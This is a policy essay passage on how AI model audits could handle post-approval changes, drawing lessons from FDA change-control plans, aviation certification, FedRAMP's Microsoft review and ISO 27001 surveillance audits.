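When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he reserved Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but said it couldn't redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The November assessment shows why it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a redaction is justified. Details of Anthropic's research methods could help a competitor, but hiding them prevents the public from testing the company's account of its own progress.

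A government body that received the unredacted report could judge whether each redaction was justified. Brundage and colleagues want unredacted reports to go to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. If nobody outside the company receives the full report, the company decides how much of the evidence for a finding others may see, even though it has the most to lose from that finding.

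### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord in which leading AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess those controls. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and an outside firm might assess controls it had helped design.

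Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. That is reason for caution about the proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Strict qualifications modelled on accountancy could exclude organisations like METR, whose staff know more about testing models than about auditing controls. Desai does acknowledge that the work needs both kinds of expertise.

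The objection doesn't depend on who makes it. A definition could begin with AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that Brundage and colleagues cite. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and says that payment shouldn't depend on the results. The definition would also need to cover access, because an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company's permission to enter the building.

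## How other industries approve products that change

Medical devices, aircraft and cloud services also change after approval, as do companies that hold security certificates. The people who oversee them have already had to decide which changes matter, who classifies each change and when an approval ends.

| Regime | Changes that matter | Who classifies them | Regular checks | If something goes wrong |
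|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices (US) | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The maker, within a plan the regulator has approved | Tests before each planned update | The maker can't release the update under the plan, and may have to recall faulty devices |
| Aviation (US) | Design changes that affect airworthiness; a repair station's new site or new kind of work | The company, but the regulator must approve major changes | Renewal every two years for repair stations abroad, after a first year | The regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate |
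| Cloud services for the US government | Those likely to affect security | The provider | Reports every three months and annual assessments | A corrective plan, which may require permission for later changes |
| Information-security certificates | Those that may stop the company meeting the standard | The company reports them, and the certifier decides what to do | An audit every year and a full one every three years | The certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate |

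### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a device maker to apply again before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out those changes without a new application.

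The plan covers only what it lists. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that the plan does not give general permission to add new uses or replace the model at will.

The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance also guards against a series of updates slowly moving the standard for new devices. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has since changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new one with the version the FDA originally authorised.

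Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows how a plan works in practice. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The maker, IMVARIA, then added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as inputs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients and applied two tests:

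- The new version had to meet the original targets. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it identifies, had to exceed 30%. Its specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly clears, had to exceed 80%.
- Neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version's, after allowing for chance.

Sensitivity rose from 41.0% with the old version to 44.6% with the new one, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Those gains could be due to chance, but the study ruled out a 10-point drop. The published figures imply that the new version corrected eight of the old one's errors and made two new ones.

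The second test alone would let accuracy fall a few points with every update. The fixed targets limit the total drop, although 30% is a low minimum. IMVARIA also reused the patients from the first version's study, which makes the comparison precise but would make a fifth or sixth version's score harder to trust.

Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, and only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues say the barriers to using the plans remain unidentified. One may be that a maker has to know its future changes before it starts selling the product.

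There is little evidence yet on whether the plans keep patients safe. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were recalled a total of 182 times. These figures don't separate devices with plans from the rest. But about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a reason to check a product most closely just after its release.

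### Aviation: amended certificates

Under US aviation regulations, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Organisations hold certificates too. A repair station must apply to amend its certificate if it moves or wants to do a kind of work the certificate doesn't cover. A US station's certificate stays in force until the station surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, but a foreign station's certificate lapses unless the FAA renews it.

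Brundage and colleagues call commercial aviation's safety record exceptional compared with other transport, and attribute it to many overlapping safeguards, including flight tests and compulsory accident reports. They also describe the industry's worst recent failure, the 737 MAX, which Boeing got approved as an amendment to the certificate of the original 737, a design from the 1960s. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

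The FAA had delegated certification of 96% of the aircraft's parts to Boeing. The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020.

Aviation defines a major change much more clearly than any of the AI proposals do. But the definition was of limited use while the people applying it reported to managers who had to meet a delivery date.

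### Cloud services: notice instead of permission

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked cloud services for US agencies since 2011, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the work. Providers used to need permission for any significant change, meaning one likely to affect security. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) admits that this requirement was one of the main reasons companies built separate versions of their services for the government.

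The 2026 rules replace permission with notice. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes as follows:

- Routine changes, such as ordinary software patches, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes, such as a larger feature update, need notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes them.
- Transformative changes, such as moving large amounts of government data to another data centre, need notice at least 30 business days before they start and again at least 10 days before. The provider must also report when it has finished the change and when it has checked it.
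- A change to the service's certification class needs a new assessment.

The provider decides which class applies and must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect. In an emergency, it can act first and send the notice later, so it doesn't have to delay an urgent security fix. FedRAMP can again require advance permission from a provider it puts on a corrective plan.

Quarterly reports have also replaced monthly submissions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The new notice rules don't become compulsory until 2027, so nobody knows yet how honestly providers will classify their changes.

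In one of FedRAMP's examples, a provider adds a model to an AI service that FedRAMP has already approved, without exposing government data to a new service. FedRAMP classes this change as adaptive, so an agency could be using the new model for two weeks before hearing about it. That may be acceptable if the only concern is where the data goes, but it is too late for an agency that wants to know whether the new model makes more mistakes.

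### An auditor paid by its client

Cloud providers hire and pay the firms that assess them. ProPublica investigated what happened when Microsoft sought approval for GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data.

FedRAMP began its review in 2020 and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft had hired two assessment firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both told FedRAMP privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the service in its official assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts privately because it knew they might not want to raise them in front of a client.

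Kratos says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan, which Kratos disputed.

FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, without having received the diagrams. A new team restarted the review in 2024, finished only two of the many services in the package, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High that December, largely because agencies were already using it, but attached conditions and a warning about unknown risks.

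The case is strong evidence that the review failed, though not that hackers got in through the gaps. The assessors had a financial reason to keep their doubts out of the official record, which a different way of paying them might have fixed. Agencies had also been allowed to adopt the product during the review, so by the end FedRAMP felt it couldn't refuse. Even an entirely independent auditor would have faced that second problem.

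Financial auditing has a longer record of the first fault, conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor was in a position to check work it had helped design. Congress later restricted such arrangements, and the United States created a body to inspect auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and paying too little attention to detail.

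### Information security: yearly audits

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. Under the rules in the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), an accredited certifier audits the company in two stages before issuing a certificate, carries out a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and repeats the full audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the surveillance audits are less thorough and test only a sample of the security controls.

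Between visits, the company must tell the certifier without delay about anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard, such as new owners, the loss of key staff or major changes to its processes.

The certificate can also lapse because an audit is late, even if no one has proved a fault. The first surveillance audit is due within 12 months. Guidance from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) describes a postponement of up to six more months, after which the certifier must suspend the certificate. The company must then repeat at least the second stage of the original audit to get it back.

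However, the certificate covers a company's management system, and the rules forbid the company from implying that it covers a product. A host could replace a model every week and remain certified. Certifiers also keep most of what they learn confidential, so a buyer can confirm that a certificate is valid but can't easily find out what the auditor saw. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works.

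### What AI auditors could copy

Agreeing changes in advance would suit the hospital's software firm if, for example, it wanted to retrain the letter-writer every three months on recent letters. Its plan could name the type of data, the dose and injection tests, the minimum score on each test, and the largest acceptable drop from the last audited version, so that small losses couldn't add up unnoticed over several updates. The firm could release any retrained version that passed. Linking the letter-writer to the pharmacy wouldn't be in the plan, so it would need a new audit.

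EU law already allows something similar. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a high-risk product doesn't need a new assessment after a change if its supplier defined and documented that change in the original assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, and a vague one could cover almost any change.

Notice periods would transfer to AI with some adjustment. Six weeks' warning of a major change would give the software firm time to repeat its tests while the old version was still running. A new model should count as a major change even if the customer's data stays in the same place.

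It is also easy to adopt for foundation models the rule that a certificate lapses after a missed audit, because applying it requires proof only that the audit didn't happen, not that the model has changed.

### What doesn't transfer

Fibresolve answers one question about one group of diseases. Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the 300 patients, so the researchers had a good independent diagnosis to compare with the software's. A foundation model has no fixed list of questions to answer. An update might improve its surgical letters, worsen its letters about children and make it more helpful to an attacker, and a plan that measures only two error rates would miss most of this. Approving changes in advance therefore suits a finished product with a narrow task much better than the foundation model underneath it.

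Foundation models also change faster than the cloud services FedRAMP authorizes. FedRAMP expects transformative changes to be rare, and small providers may go years without one. A developer that made a major change every three weeks, with six weeks' notice of each, would always have about two notice periods running at once, so its customers would need to test one version while preparing for the next.

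The hardest difference to overcome is in measuring harm. Investigators can count crashes, and doctors can check a diagnosis against a tissue sample. An AI evaluator can count refusals, but nobody knows how many attacks a given refusal rate prevents, or how far the rate could acceptably fall. A 10-point margin is meaningful for a diagnostic test because doctors know how much harm a missed diagnosis does, but evaluators have no comparable basis for choosing a margin for deception.

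### Did the older regimes wait for good measures?

Supporters of continuous AI audits can reply that regulators in other industries started with rough methods and improved the rules as they learned from failures. They can also argue that AI audits would never begin if regulators waited for perfect tests.

The history of medical change plans partly supports them. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and authorised the first plan for an AI device in the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before it issued final guidance. An FDA official told a conference that the agency and industry were still learning how to use the plans, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. But the uncertainty was about the procedure, since doctors had already been measuring sensitivity and specificity for decades.

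Similarly, the United States issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, long before engineers had modern ways to calculate the risk of failure, but crashes were obvious without them. Modern financial auditing also began in the 19th century without today's standards, many of which followed scandals, but investors could at least see when a company had run out of money.

Even a good measure may go unused. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness. Regulators of AI models could likewise keep approving updates for years without finding out whether the approvals made anyone safer.

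Cloud security is the closest parallel, because serious failures can stay hidden and experts disagree about what evidence is sufficient. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, started before it had settled what evidence to require. Starting early gave agencies a common process, but nine years later FedRAMP's reviewers and Microsoft were still arguing about what a data diagram should contain. Microsoft's representative blamed the lack of any standard for drawing one. Microsoft's product spread through the government during the dispute.

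The reply is therefore right about procedures such as notice periods, change records and expiry dates, which can start now and improve with use. It is a much weaker defence of certifying that a foundation model is safe, because the regimes that improved most had failures that everyone could see.
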